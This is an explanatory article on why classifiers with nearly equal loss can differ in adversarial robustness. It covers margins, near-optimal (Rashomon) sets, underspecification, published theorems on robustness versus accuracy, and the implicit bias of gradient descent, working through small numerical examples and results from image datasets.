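# Do classifiers with nearly the same loss respond differently to adversarial inputs, and can they be told apart?

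## How can two classifiers have the same loss and different decision boundaries?

A classifier is a function that gives each input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, called its weights, to make a loss small. The loss is a penalty for outputs that fit the known labels badly, averaged over the training examples. Practitioners then test the classifier on held-out data, examples from the same source that were not used in training. The share it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy, or clean accuracy.

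Many different classifiers can do equally well on loss and held-out accuracy, because both depend only on examples from one source, while a classifier assigns a label to every possible input. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one label to another, and many boundaries can run through the gap between the same two groups of examples. Classifiers with different boundaries may agree on almost everything the training source produces and still disagree on other inputs, including adversarial inputs and inputs that reflect distribution shift. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose, usually within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of later inputs, such as a hospital with another make of scanner.

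Geometry is enough to show that two classifiers can have the same loss and different decision boundaries, even with only three weights. That such boundaries exist does not mean that ordinary training produces them or that a test would reveal them. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

### Loss, margin and the size of a change

A linear classifier with two labels, + and −, computes a score w·x + b for each input x, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, possibly zero. It returns the sign of the score, and its decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. A common training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the score if the true label is + and the negated score if it is −, so u is positive when the classifier is right.

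The logistic loss keeps falling as u grows and never reaches zero. If a linear boundary can separate the training data, no finite weights minimize the loss, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues explain in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), and an algorithm that keeps lowering the loss must keep lengthening w. The predictions of a classifier without a constant depend only on the direction of w, so doubling every weight lowers the loss without moving the boundary. A lower loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean a different boundary, let alone a better-placed one.

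The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Measuring that distance requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an adversary limited in this norm can change every coordinate by the full limit at once. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example for an input x with label y as a point x + δ that the classifier does not label y, where the norm of δ is at most ε, the perturbation limit. Zhao includes the norm in the definition because "robust to changes of size 0.1" has no meaning without a way to measure size.

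For a linear classifier there is an exact formula:

margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, the most that an input change of size one can move the score. Under the Euclidean norm, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. Under the maximum norm, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the adversary does best by shifting every coordinate by the full allowance in whichever direction hurts the classifier. With a thousand weights of 0.01 each, shifting one coordinate by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001, but shifting all of them by 0.1 moves it by 1.

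Robust accuracy applies the same idea to a whole test set. It is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation limit. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary can always leave an input unchanged.

### Three classifiers with one loss

Take a training set of two points in three dimensions, (1, 0.1, 0) with the label + and (−1, −0.1, 0) with the label −. There is no constant b. Consider the linear classifiers with weights (5, 0, 0), (0, 50, 0) and (5, 0, 500). On the + point their scores are:

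- for (5, 0, 0): 5 × 1 = 5
- for (0, 50, 0): 50 × 0.1 = 5
- for (5, 0, 500): 5 × 1 + 500 × 0 = 5

On the − point every score is −5, which is again 5 in the right direction. All three classifiers therefore have exactly the same logistic loss on each point, log(1 + e^(−5)), or about 0.0067.

The Euclidean margins differ. The weight vectors (5, 0, 0), (0, 50, 0) and (5, 0, 500) have lengths of 5, 50 and just over 500, and dividing the score of 5 by each length gives margins of 1, 0.1 and about 0.01. To cross the boundary of (5, 0, 0), an adversary has to move the first coordinate of the + point from 1 to 0, which is halfway to the other class, so a mistake there would hardly count as an adversarial example. To cross the boundary of (5, 0, 500), the adversary only has to move the third coordinate from 0 to slightly below −0.01. At (1, 0.1, −0.011), this classifier's score is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 and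 the label flips, while (5, 0, 0) and (0, 50, 0) still give a score of 5.

The training data doesn't determine the third weight, which could be 500 or any other number without changing the loss. Both training points have a third coordinate of zero, so this weight contributes nothing to either score, and the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero. The other two weights are partly free too, because the loss depends on them only through the sum w₁ + 0.1w₂, and any pair that makes this sum 5 gives the same loss. The second coordinate is always a tenth of the first in the training data, so you can't tell from the data which of the two is really related to the label.

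The classifiers can give different answers even without an adversary. Suppose a new instrument adds noise to the third coordinate, spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02. The answers of (5, 0, 0) and (0, 50, 0) stay the same, but (5, 0, 500) gets a quarter of the noisy + inputs wrong. Suppose instead that a new data source reverses the relation between the first two coordinates, so that the + point becomes (1, −0.1, 0). Then (0, 50, 0) gets every input wrong, and the other two classifiers are unaffected.

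Real data also have directions in which they barely vary. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images. Pixels near the edge of these images are never lit. The researchers chose a direction u in which the training images hardly varied and added k·u to the classifier's weights, for five values of k from 0 to 100. All five resulting classifiers had a test error of 2.0%, but as k increased, a smaller change to an image of a 3 was enough to make the classifier label it a 7. The researchers built these classifiers by hand, so the result shows that such classifiers exist but doesn't show whether training would produce them.

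The flat direction only has to be nearly flat. In an earlier paper, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin calculated how many labels change when a boundary tilts towards a direction of low variance. In their example, the data follow a normal distribution whose variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. Accuracy on a modest test set could easily fail to show this difference.

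### Which boundary is the most robust?

Which linear classifier is most robust generally depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits a result from robust optimisation: when a linear boundary can separate the data, the linear classifier that withstands the largest perturbation is also the one with the largest margin. Among linear classifiers that score at least 1 on every training point, it is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm, and changing the norm changes the dual norm being minimised.

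In the two-point example, fixing the score at 5 means that w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 5 and the loss stays at 0.0067. The margin is then 5 divided by the dual norm of the weight vector. For the Euclidean norm, the shortest weight vector that meets this condition is (4.95, 0.495, 0), which is parallel to the training point and gives a margin of 1.005. No boundary without a constant term can have a larger margin, because it must pass through the origin, which is 1.005 from the training point.

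Under the maximum norm, the margin is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on the second coordinate adds as much to that sum as a unit on the first but only a tenth as much to the score, so all the weight should go on the first. The classifier (5, 0, 0) has a margin of 1, whereas (4.95, 0.495, 0) has a margin of 5/5.445, about 0.92. If the adversary is instead limited in the total change summed over coordinates, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. The margin is then largest when the weight is spread evenly over the first two coordinates, as in (4.55, 4.55, 0).

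| Weights | Loss per point | Euclidean margin | Margin, equal change to every coordinate | Margin, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.0067 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4.95, 0.495, 0) | 0.0067 | 1.005 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| (4.55, 4.55, 0) | 0.0067 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| (0, 50, 0) | 0.0067 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (5, 0, 500) | 0.0067 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Changing the norm reorders the top rows of this table but not the bottom ones. The norms cannot differ by much here because there are only three coordinates. They can differ far more when there are many coordinates. For example, a classifier that puts equal weight on all 3,072 numbers of a small colour image has a Euclidean margin about 55 times its maximum-norm margin.

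For a linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every input's margin by the same factor, so the inputs keep their order from most to least fragile. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that this fails for curved boundaries, where the pattern of fragility can change with the norm. A network that looks robust under one norm may not be robust under another.

### The near-optimal set

The example compared classifiers with exactly equal loss. In practice nobody cares about the sixth decimal place, and the useful object is the set of all models that are good enough. Given a class F of models, a loss L and a tolerance τ, the near-optimal set is

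R(τ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + τ }

where f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss. The literature calls it the Rashomon set. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the definition in two versions, one with the loss on the sample at hand and one with the expected loss over the whole source, and note that τ typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1–3%. (They write the tolerance as ε, as most authors do. That letter is already taken here by the perturbation limit, and the two have nothing to do with each other.)

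The set has no single correct width, and other definitions of it differ in ways that matter when comparing results. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures the loss on held-out data instead of training data. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a reference model that performs satisfactorily instead of the best model, and lets the tolerance depend on the application.

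In the two-point example, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. With a tolerance of 0.01 per point, the near-optimal set consists of all weights for which w₁ + 0.1w₂ is at least 4.6, and the third weight can take any value. A stricter tolerance raises the 4.6, but the set still contains every boundary through the origin that separates the two points, however close it runs to them. This is because multiplying the weights by a large enough number brings the loss below any positive tolerance without moving the boundary.

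A penalty on large weights can rule out some of these classifiers, and the definition of Hsu and colleagues allows for one. Adding 0.0001 times the squared length of w to the loss gives a penalty of 0.0025 for (5, 0, 0), 0.25 for (0, 50, 0) and about 25 for (5, 0, 500). At a tolerance of 0.01, only (5, 0, 0) is still near-optimal. The number of near-optimal boundaries therefore depends on the training objective as well as the data.

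### Different weights, same function

Neural networks pass the input through layers of simple units, and many settings of their weights compute the same function. A large set of near-optimal weights may therefore contain few different classifiers. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in the domain.

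The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, changes W₁ to PW₁ and W₂ to W₂Pᵀ, where P is the matrix that performs the swap. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that because σ treats all units alike, σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), so the two swaps cancel and the output stays the same. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If σ is the common ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number also preserves the output, which gives a continuous range of equivalent weights.

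These variants all have the same decision boundary, so no adversarial input could distinguish them. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish such strict symmetries from looser ones that preserve the outputs only on some of the data. Changing the third weight in the two-point example is a looser symmetry, because it preserves the score only where the third coordinate is zero. The looser symmetries are the ones that allow fragile boundaries.

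Models that compute different functions may still make very similar predictions. Counting near-optimal models therefore doesn't measure how much their predictions differ, or how much they rely on different input features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* treats these as three separate properties.

### Underspecification

While the near-optimal set describes the models in a class, underspecification describes the models a training procedure could return. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a procedure as underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The two-point example is such a system,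 since it has three unknowns and both training points give the same equation, w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 5.

A classifier can be in the near-optimal set even if training never returns it. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights against its derivative. The derivative with respect to the third weight is always zero, so that weight keeps its starting value. For example, the classifier (5, 0, 500) is in the near-optimal set, but a run that starts the third weight at 0 never returns it. If the run starts the third weight at a random value instead, the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines how fragile the resulting classifier is.

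D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology in which the data come from exactly the model being fitted. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same rate and fit the early case counts identically, but some of these pairs predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

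Classifiers can also fail on new data because the training data favor the wrong cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier trained on such photographs does better on held-out photographs if it uses the ink. Every well-trained model should share this defect, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. When a problem is underspecified, by contrast, several cues work about equally well on held-out data, so the defect should vary from one training run to the next. They found this pattern when they retrained image and medical models while changing little more than the random seed.

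## Do robust and fragile boundaries with equal loss both exist?

Robust and fragile linear classifiers with equal loss both exist, as long as the data leave some direction free. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for neural networks. For a large family of data sources, two networks with the same layers and layer sizes can both have zero loss on all the training and validation data, even though tiny changes to the input flip the label of nearly half the points in one network and of no points in the other. The weights of the two networks can be as close together as you like.

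### Data on the corners of a box

The proof places data exactly where the fragile network's decision boundary runs. Each input has n coordinates, and half the data has each label. The points labelled 1 are the 2ⁿ corners of a box centred on the origin, (±1/√n, …, ±1/√n), all equally likely. The points labelled 0 lie on the sphere through those corners, but only where at least one coordinate has absolute value greater than (1 + γ)/√n. Two points with different labels are therefore always at least γ/√n apart, so γ sets the gap between the classes. For example, with n = 4 and γ = 0.4, the corners are (±0.5, ±0.5, ±0.5, ±0.5), the point (1, 0, 0, 0) can occur with label 0, and the gap is 0.2.

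The fragile network outputs 1 on and inside the box, and 0 everywhere else. It needs 2n hidden units, one for each face. Each unit outputs zero when the input is on the inner side of its face and a positive number when the input is beyond it. The network's score is minus the sum of these outputs, and a final threshold maps a score of zero to 1 and a negative score to 0. This classifies every point correctly, so the loss is zero for any loss function that is zero exactly when output and label agree.

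But every point labelled 1 lies on the boundary. A random nudge, however short, keeps a corner inside the box only if it moves all n coordinates inwards, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. With four coordinates, 15 nudges in 16 flip the label, and with 30, all but about one in a billion do. A little random noise would therefore immediately reveal that this particular network is fragile. There is a probability above 99.9% that at least 4,800 points in a sample of 10,000 are fragile in this way. A single nudge can flip thousands of them together.

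The robust network has the same units and weights but puts each face further out by half the gap. In the example, the faces move from 0.5 to 0.6. Every point labelled 1 is now 0.1 inside the box and every point labelled 0 is more than 0.1 outside it, so no change shorter than 0.1 alters a label. The loss is still zero. The two networks differ only in the constants that position the faces. Each constant differs by κγ/(2√n), where κ scales the inputs of the hidden units without affecting the labels. The distance between the two networks is therefore proportional to κ and can be made arbitrarily small or large.

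An earlier theorem left open whether the architecture caused the fragility. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) showed that for certain data sources, every accurate network of a fixed size is fragile on some of its data, while a stable and accurate network exists only at a size that depends on the data. In the 2023 theorem, both networks are the same size.

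The near-optimal set of a small model class may still contain no robust classifier. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) study classifiers whose error on noisy training labels is lower than any classifier could achieve on the whole source of the data. Under a technical condition on how the inputs spread out, they prove that such a classifier must have a small average margin if it has only about as many parameters as there are training examples. A large average margin requires roughly as many parameters as examples times input dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that would be about 150 million parameters, or fewer if the images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels.

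### What a check on the data guarantees

Bastounis and colleagues show that the robust network can be proved to withstand every change below the limit at every training and validation point and still be fragile at the next input. They alter the data source by moving k of the 2ⁿ corners outwards, onto the corners of the robust network's wider box. The network still labels the moved points correctly, but they lie on its boundary. A random input is one of the moved corners with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, so M random inputs include none of them with probability (1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)ᴹ.

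With 30 coordinates, 1,000 moved corners and 100,000 data points, that probability is about 95%. The proof that the network is robust at all 100,000 points would then be correct, but the source would still produce inputs at which the network is fragile.

However, they would turn up only about once in two million draws, and the same argument doesn't apply to a common weakness. If one input in 10,000 were fragile, the chance that 100,000 fresh inputs would all pass is about one in 22,000. A check that finds no fragile inputs therefore limits how often they occur, provided that later inputs come from the same source, but it can't show that there are none. Bastounis and colleagues say that keeping this risk low would take a dataset that grows exponentially with n. Even if fragile inputs are rare, an adversary who can choose the input needs only one of them.

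### Does a loss that rewards larger margins break the tie?

Real photographs do not lie on the corners of a box, and the theorem doesn't show that they allow the same kind of tie in loss. A second limitation is the hard threshold. The loss depends only on the final 0 or 1, so a point on the boundary adds no more loss than a point deep inside the box. Practitioners normally use a loss that depends on the score before the threshold, such as the logistic loss.

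With both networks unchanged, the fragile one has a slightly lower logistic loss than the robust one. Both give every point labelled 1 a score of exactly 0, because no hidden unit is active on or inside the box, so the loss there is log 2, or about 0.69. At points labelled 0, the fragile network has the lower loss because its faces are closer in and the points lie further beyond them. In the four-coordinate example, with ReLU units and κ = 10, the point (1, 0, 0, 0) has a score of −5 in the fragile network and −4 in the robust one, which gives losses of 0.007 and 0.018.

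But neither network minimises the logistic loss. Adding a constant of 2 to the fragile network's score lowers the average loss on a corner and the point (1, 0, 0, 0) from 0.35 to 0.09. It also moves the boundary 0.1 away from the corners, which equals the robust network's margin. So this loss does penalise a boundary that runs exactly through the data.

It doesn't rule out one that runs very close to them. With κ = 10,000 and a constant of 10, the average loss falls to about 0.00002, but the margin at the corners is only 0.0005. As in the two-point example, larger weights can make the loss small without making the margin large.

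According to Bastounis and colleagues, penalizing large weights or steep scores does not remove the fragile points, because shrinking κ makes the score as flat as you like without changing any label. Limiting the slope does protect against small changes to the input if the score also has a minimum size. If the score is at least 1 in the right direction and moves by at most L per unit of change in the input, then no change shorter than 1/L can flip the label. This guarantee does not cover the networks in the theorem because their score at the corners is 0. With ordinary losses, then, the robust and fragile boundaries have nearly equal loss rather than exactly equal loss, and which of them gradient descent selects is a separate problem.

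### Fragility as the price of accuracy

All of this assumes that a robust classifier with equally low loss exists. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a data source for which none does. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability 95%. Each of d other features is random, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

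With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01 while the mean stays at 0.03y, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average almost always wrong. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

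The theorem covers every classifier for this source. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. To get above 95%, a classifier must follow the weak features when the strong feature is wrong. The adversary can take an input whose strong feature is correct and give it the weak features of the other class, which makes it look just like one of those cases. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the adversary, which is too low for the near-optimal set at a tolerance of one or two percentage points.

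Rewarding margins doesn't produce a robust classifier here. Tsipras and colleagues also analyse the loss of the soft-margin support vector machine, which penalises every input whose score for the correct class is below 1. The linear classifier that minimises this loss over the whole source has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. More data wouldn't change this, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

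In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an adversary can destroy or reverse that correlation within the perturbation limit. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, almost all of the resulting training set looks mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on the unaltered test images.

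The classifier got 63.3% of real photographs right when the other class was chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the other class depended on the true one, so the visible content of every image pointed to a wrong label, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore carry information that also helps classify real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

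This is good evidence that fragile features are predictive and that ordinary networks use them, but weaker evidence that accuracy requires them. Ilyas and colleagues mention a simple dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although training with any standard loss leads to an accurate but fragile one.

### How far apart are the classes in real images?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image data are more like that last case. They measured the distance, under the maximum norm, from each training image to the nearest one with a different label in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from a limited set of classes). Excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, even the closest pairs were about 3 to 36 times as far apart as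 the usual perturbation limit.

Such a gap makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. A correctly labelled image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change of size r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so its own class is still at least as close as the others. On CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart, which would make r about 0.106, compared with the usual limit of 0.031 on adversarial changes.

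Yang and colleagues use the measured gaps between classes to dispute that Tsipras and colleagues' example applies to images. In that example, the classes overlap because normally distributed noise is unbounded, and the adversary can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class means. The gaps measured in the image collections rule out both. However, the measurements cover only the images in those collections, whereas the proof requires a gap for every image the source could produce. The proof also requires a classifier built from the full extent of each class, which no finite sample provides.

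The same paper compares ordinary training with several methods that make networks robust. Most of these use a form of adversarial training, which uses an attack to alter the training inputs at every step and trains the network to lower its loss on the altered inputs. For each collection, the table pairs an ordinary network with one of the robust ones.

| Images | Perturbation limit | Closest pair with different labels | Ordinary network: clean / robust accuracy | Robust network: clean / robust accuracy |
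|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.2% / 59.8% | 99.3% / 97.2% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.9% / 2.7% | 94.1% / 62.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.5% / 7.9% | 92.3% / 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.8% / 0.0% | 84.7% / 52.3% |

On MNIST, the two networks have the same architecture and practically the same clean accuracy, and their robust accuracy differs by 37 points. That is the pair the theorem describes, on real data and without a hand-built boundary, although the robust network needed a special training method. On SVHN and Restricted ImageNet the robust network gives up between one and two points, which is within the usual tolerance for a near-optimal set. On CIFAR-10 it gives up nine. (The attack took only ten steps, so a stronger one would lower the robust figures.)

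Yang and colleagues attributed the remaining loss to poor generalisation. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93.5% under attack, but only 83.5% of the test images, and 43.5% under attack. Its boundary was accurate and robust around the training images, but much less so around new ones.

A robust classifier can exist without being learnable from a realistic amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues this using a family of data sources, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. An algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate classifier for any of these sources from a sample, but that doesn't mean it can learn the robust one.

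Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) reach a similar position from a more optimistic result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They prove that if the model class is flexible enough, the boundary of the most robust classifier lies close to the most accurate boundary possible, within a distance of order ε when the accurate boundary is smooth and √ε when it has corners. This is consistent with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because the constant in the smooth case typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the limit in that example shrinks only in proportion to the inverse of its square root. With finite data, the guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and for raw CIFAR-10 images that number would have thousands of digits.

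### Adding input dimensions

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) studied how the trade-off arises. They spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant value. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image network, rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, although the constant pixels carry no information about the image. Robust accuracy was 0.00% under attacks that could change every pixel of the enlarged image by up to 8/255. Resetting the inserted pixels to their constant value raised accuracy to 86.25% after the strongest set of attacks and to between 60% and 88% after the others, so most of the damage had come through those pixels.

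This resembles the free third weight in the two-point example, since the training data never vary along the inserted pixels. But the experiment is weak evidence that greater accuracy reduces robustness, because the network without inserted pixels already had an average robust accuracy of 0.06%, which could hardly fall further. The 86.25% figure is not a robust accuracy either, because the attacks did not take the reset into account. An adversary who knew about the reset would alter only the original pixels, and such attacks defeated the ordinary network almost every time. The enlarged images also gave attacks more pixels to alter, since 24 of every 25 were inserted.

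The results also depend on the spacing. With the grid only twice the original width, clean accuracy was still 95.13%, but resetting the inserted pixels recovered only 0.02% on average. The first layer of that network moved across the image in steps of two pixels, so each weight was applied either only to original pixels or only to inserted ones. Weights applied only to inserted zeros had no effect on the loss, and the standard penalty on large weights would have shrunk them towards zero. That would explain why the attacks worked through the original pixels instead. Bai and colleagues offer a different explanation, that when the network's steps line up with the grid, it learns less sharply that the inserted pixels are constant. Under either explanation, the accuracy gain did not depend on fragility along the added dimensions.

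### What retraining should show

Retraining a model from different random seeds can help compare the two views, just as it helps separate underspecification from a structural failure. If fragility arises by chance during training, copies with equal clean accuracy should differ in robust accuracy, and an adversarial input made for one copy should often fail on the others. If fragility comes from predictive features that every accurate copy uses, the copies should be about equally fragile, and attacks should often transfer between them.

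Tsipras and colleagues predict that adversarial inputs transfer even between classifiers trained on separate samples from their data source. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives transfer for another theoretical model of data, in which two classifiers that rarely disagree must share most of their adversarial perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures and found that the better an architecture learned from the relabelled images, the more often adversarial inputs made for the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

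However, transfer would not prove that robust boundaries don't exist. Training could reach the same fragile boundary every time even though a robust one with equal loss exists, as in the simple dataset that Ilyas and colleagues mention.

Crawford and colleagues found both patterns in the same network. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and four copies from other random seeds, attacked the first network, and measured how far each successful adversarial input shifted the average output of the copies. They divided that shift by the typical difference between real images of the two classes, so a score near 0 means the copies' average output barely changed. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful inputs scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the limit most CIFAR-10 studies use.

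So the smallest successful changes mostly exploit quirks of a single training run, while larger ones mostly exploit something the copies share. The quirks may still exist at 8/255, since an attack that follows the steepest rise in the loss tends to find the shared features first. Repeating an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, Crawford and colleagues also made adversarial inputs designed not to transfer, relabelled them, and trained new networks on them. These networks classified 11.3% of real test images correctly with random target classes and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing.

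## Why does gradient descent settle on fragile boundaries?

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data, but gradient descent reaches only some of them. This tendency is called implicit bias, and it exists even when no term in the loss rewards it. In a linear classifier, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the largest Euclidean margin. In a network with a hidden layer, it tends towards solutions that fit the data with small weights. For some kinds of data, these solutions put the boundary close to the data, even though the same network could fit the data equally well with a boundary much further away.

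### Margins in weight space and in input space

Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that as gradient descent lengthens the weights of a linear classifier on separable data, their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. In the earlier example with two training points, both points push the weights along (1, 0.1, 0), so a run that starts with all weights at zero has, from its first step, the boundary most robust to Euclidean perturbations.

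The theorem holds for any starting weights, but it describes the limit of endless training. Suppose the third weight, which training never changes, starts at 500. The other two weights grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of 1, they would need more than 10²⁰⁰ steps to match it, but only a few if it started at 1.

A related theorem covers networks in which multiplying every weight by a number α multiplies the score by a fixed power of α. The literature calls these networks homogeneous. They include ReLU networks, as long as only the first hidden layer has constants and no connection skips a layer. The theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow has brought the logistic loss low enough to classify every training example correctly, the loss falls to zero and the weights grow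 without limit. Their direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here θ is the vector of all the network's weights and constants, f is the score, and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are first-order conditions for a minimum. Vardi notes that such a point may not be even a local minimum, just as a function's derivative can be zero at a point that isn't a minimum. The theorem therefore shows that training tends towards short weight vectors, but not that it finds the shortest one.

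This problem maximises a margin in the space of weights, which is how high the network can score its training examples with weights of a given length. In a linear classifier, increasing this margin also increases the distance between the inputs and the boundary, but in a network with a hidden layer, a larger margin can conflict with a larger distance.

### One hundred clusters

Suppose the data form k tight clusters, half labelled + and half labelled −. Their centres μ₁, …, μₖ all have length R and are at right angles to each other. One classifier adds up the centres with their signs, w = Σ yⱼμⱼ, and takes the sign of w·x. At the centre μᵢ every other term is zero, so the score is yᵢR². The length of w is R√k, because w is the sum of k perpendicular vectors of length R. The margin is therefore R²/(R√k) = R/√k.

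A nearest-centre classifier instead gives each input the label of the closest centre. Any two centres are R√2 apart and the boundary runs midway between those with different labels, so the margin is R/√2. With 100 clusters, both classifiers label every cluster correctly, but the margin is 0.10R for the summing classifier and 0.71R for the nearest-centre classifier.

The summing classifier is fragile because an adversary can make a small change in all 100 directions at once. If R = 10, the score at a + centre is 100. Moving the input 0.1 in the direction of each of the 50 − centres, and 0.1 in the opposite direction to each of the 50 + centres, lowers the score by 1 per centre, or 100 in total. The whole change has a length of only 1. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give that name to this reliance on a combination of all the clusters instead of each one separately.

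The next table shows why small weights favour averaging. It compares three ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for 100 clusters and R = 10. All three score exactly +1 or −1 on every centre, so they have the same loss there. Each network's two layers are scaled to make the weight norm as small as possible without changing the output.

| Hidden units | Squared length of weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|
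| Two, one for the average of each class | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| One per centre, without constants | 20 | 1.4 |
| One per centre, each with a negative constant | 204 | 5 |

In the most robust network, each unit's negative constant keeps it off until the input comes close to the unit's centre. A small change to an input then affects only one unit. But the constants count towards the length of the weight vector, and its squared length is about 70 times the averaging network's.

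### Training points at nearly right angles

The comparison between networks with and without constants comes from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), who prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the conflict affects every network that gradient flow can converge to in their setting. The training set has m points of length √d in d dimensions. The labels can be anything as long as each class has a fixed share of the points. The points must be nearly at right angles to each other, and m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two points. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and can be of any width.

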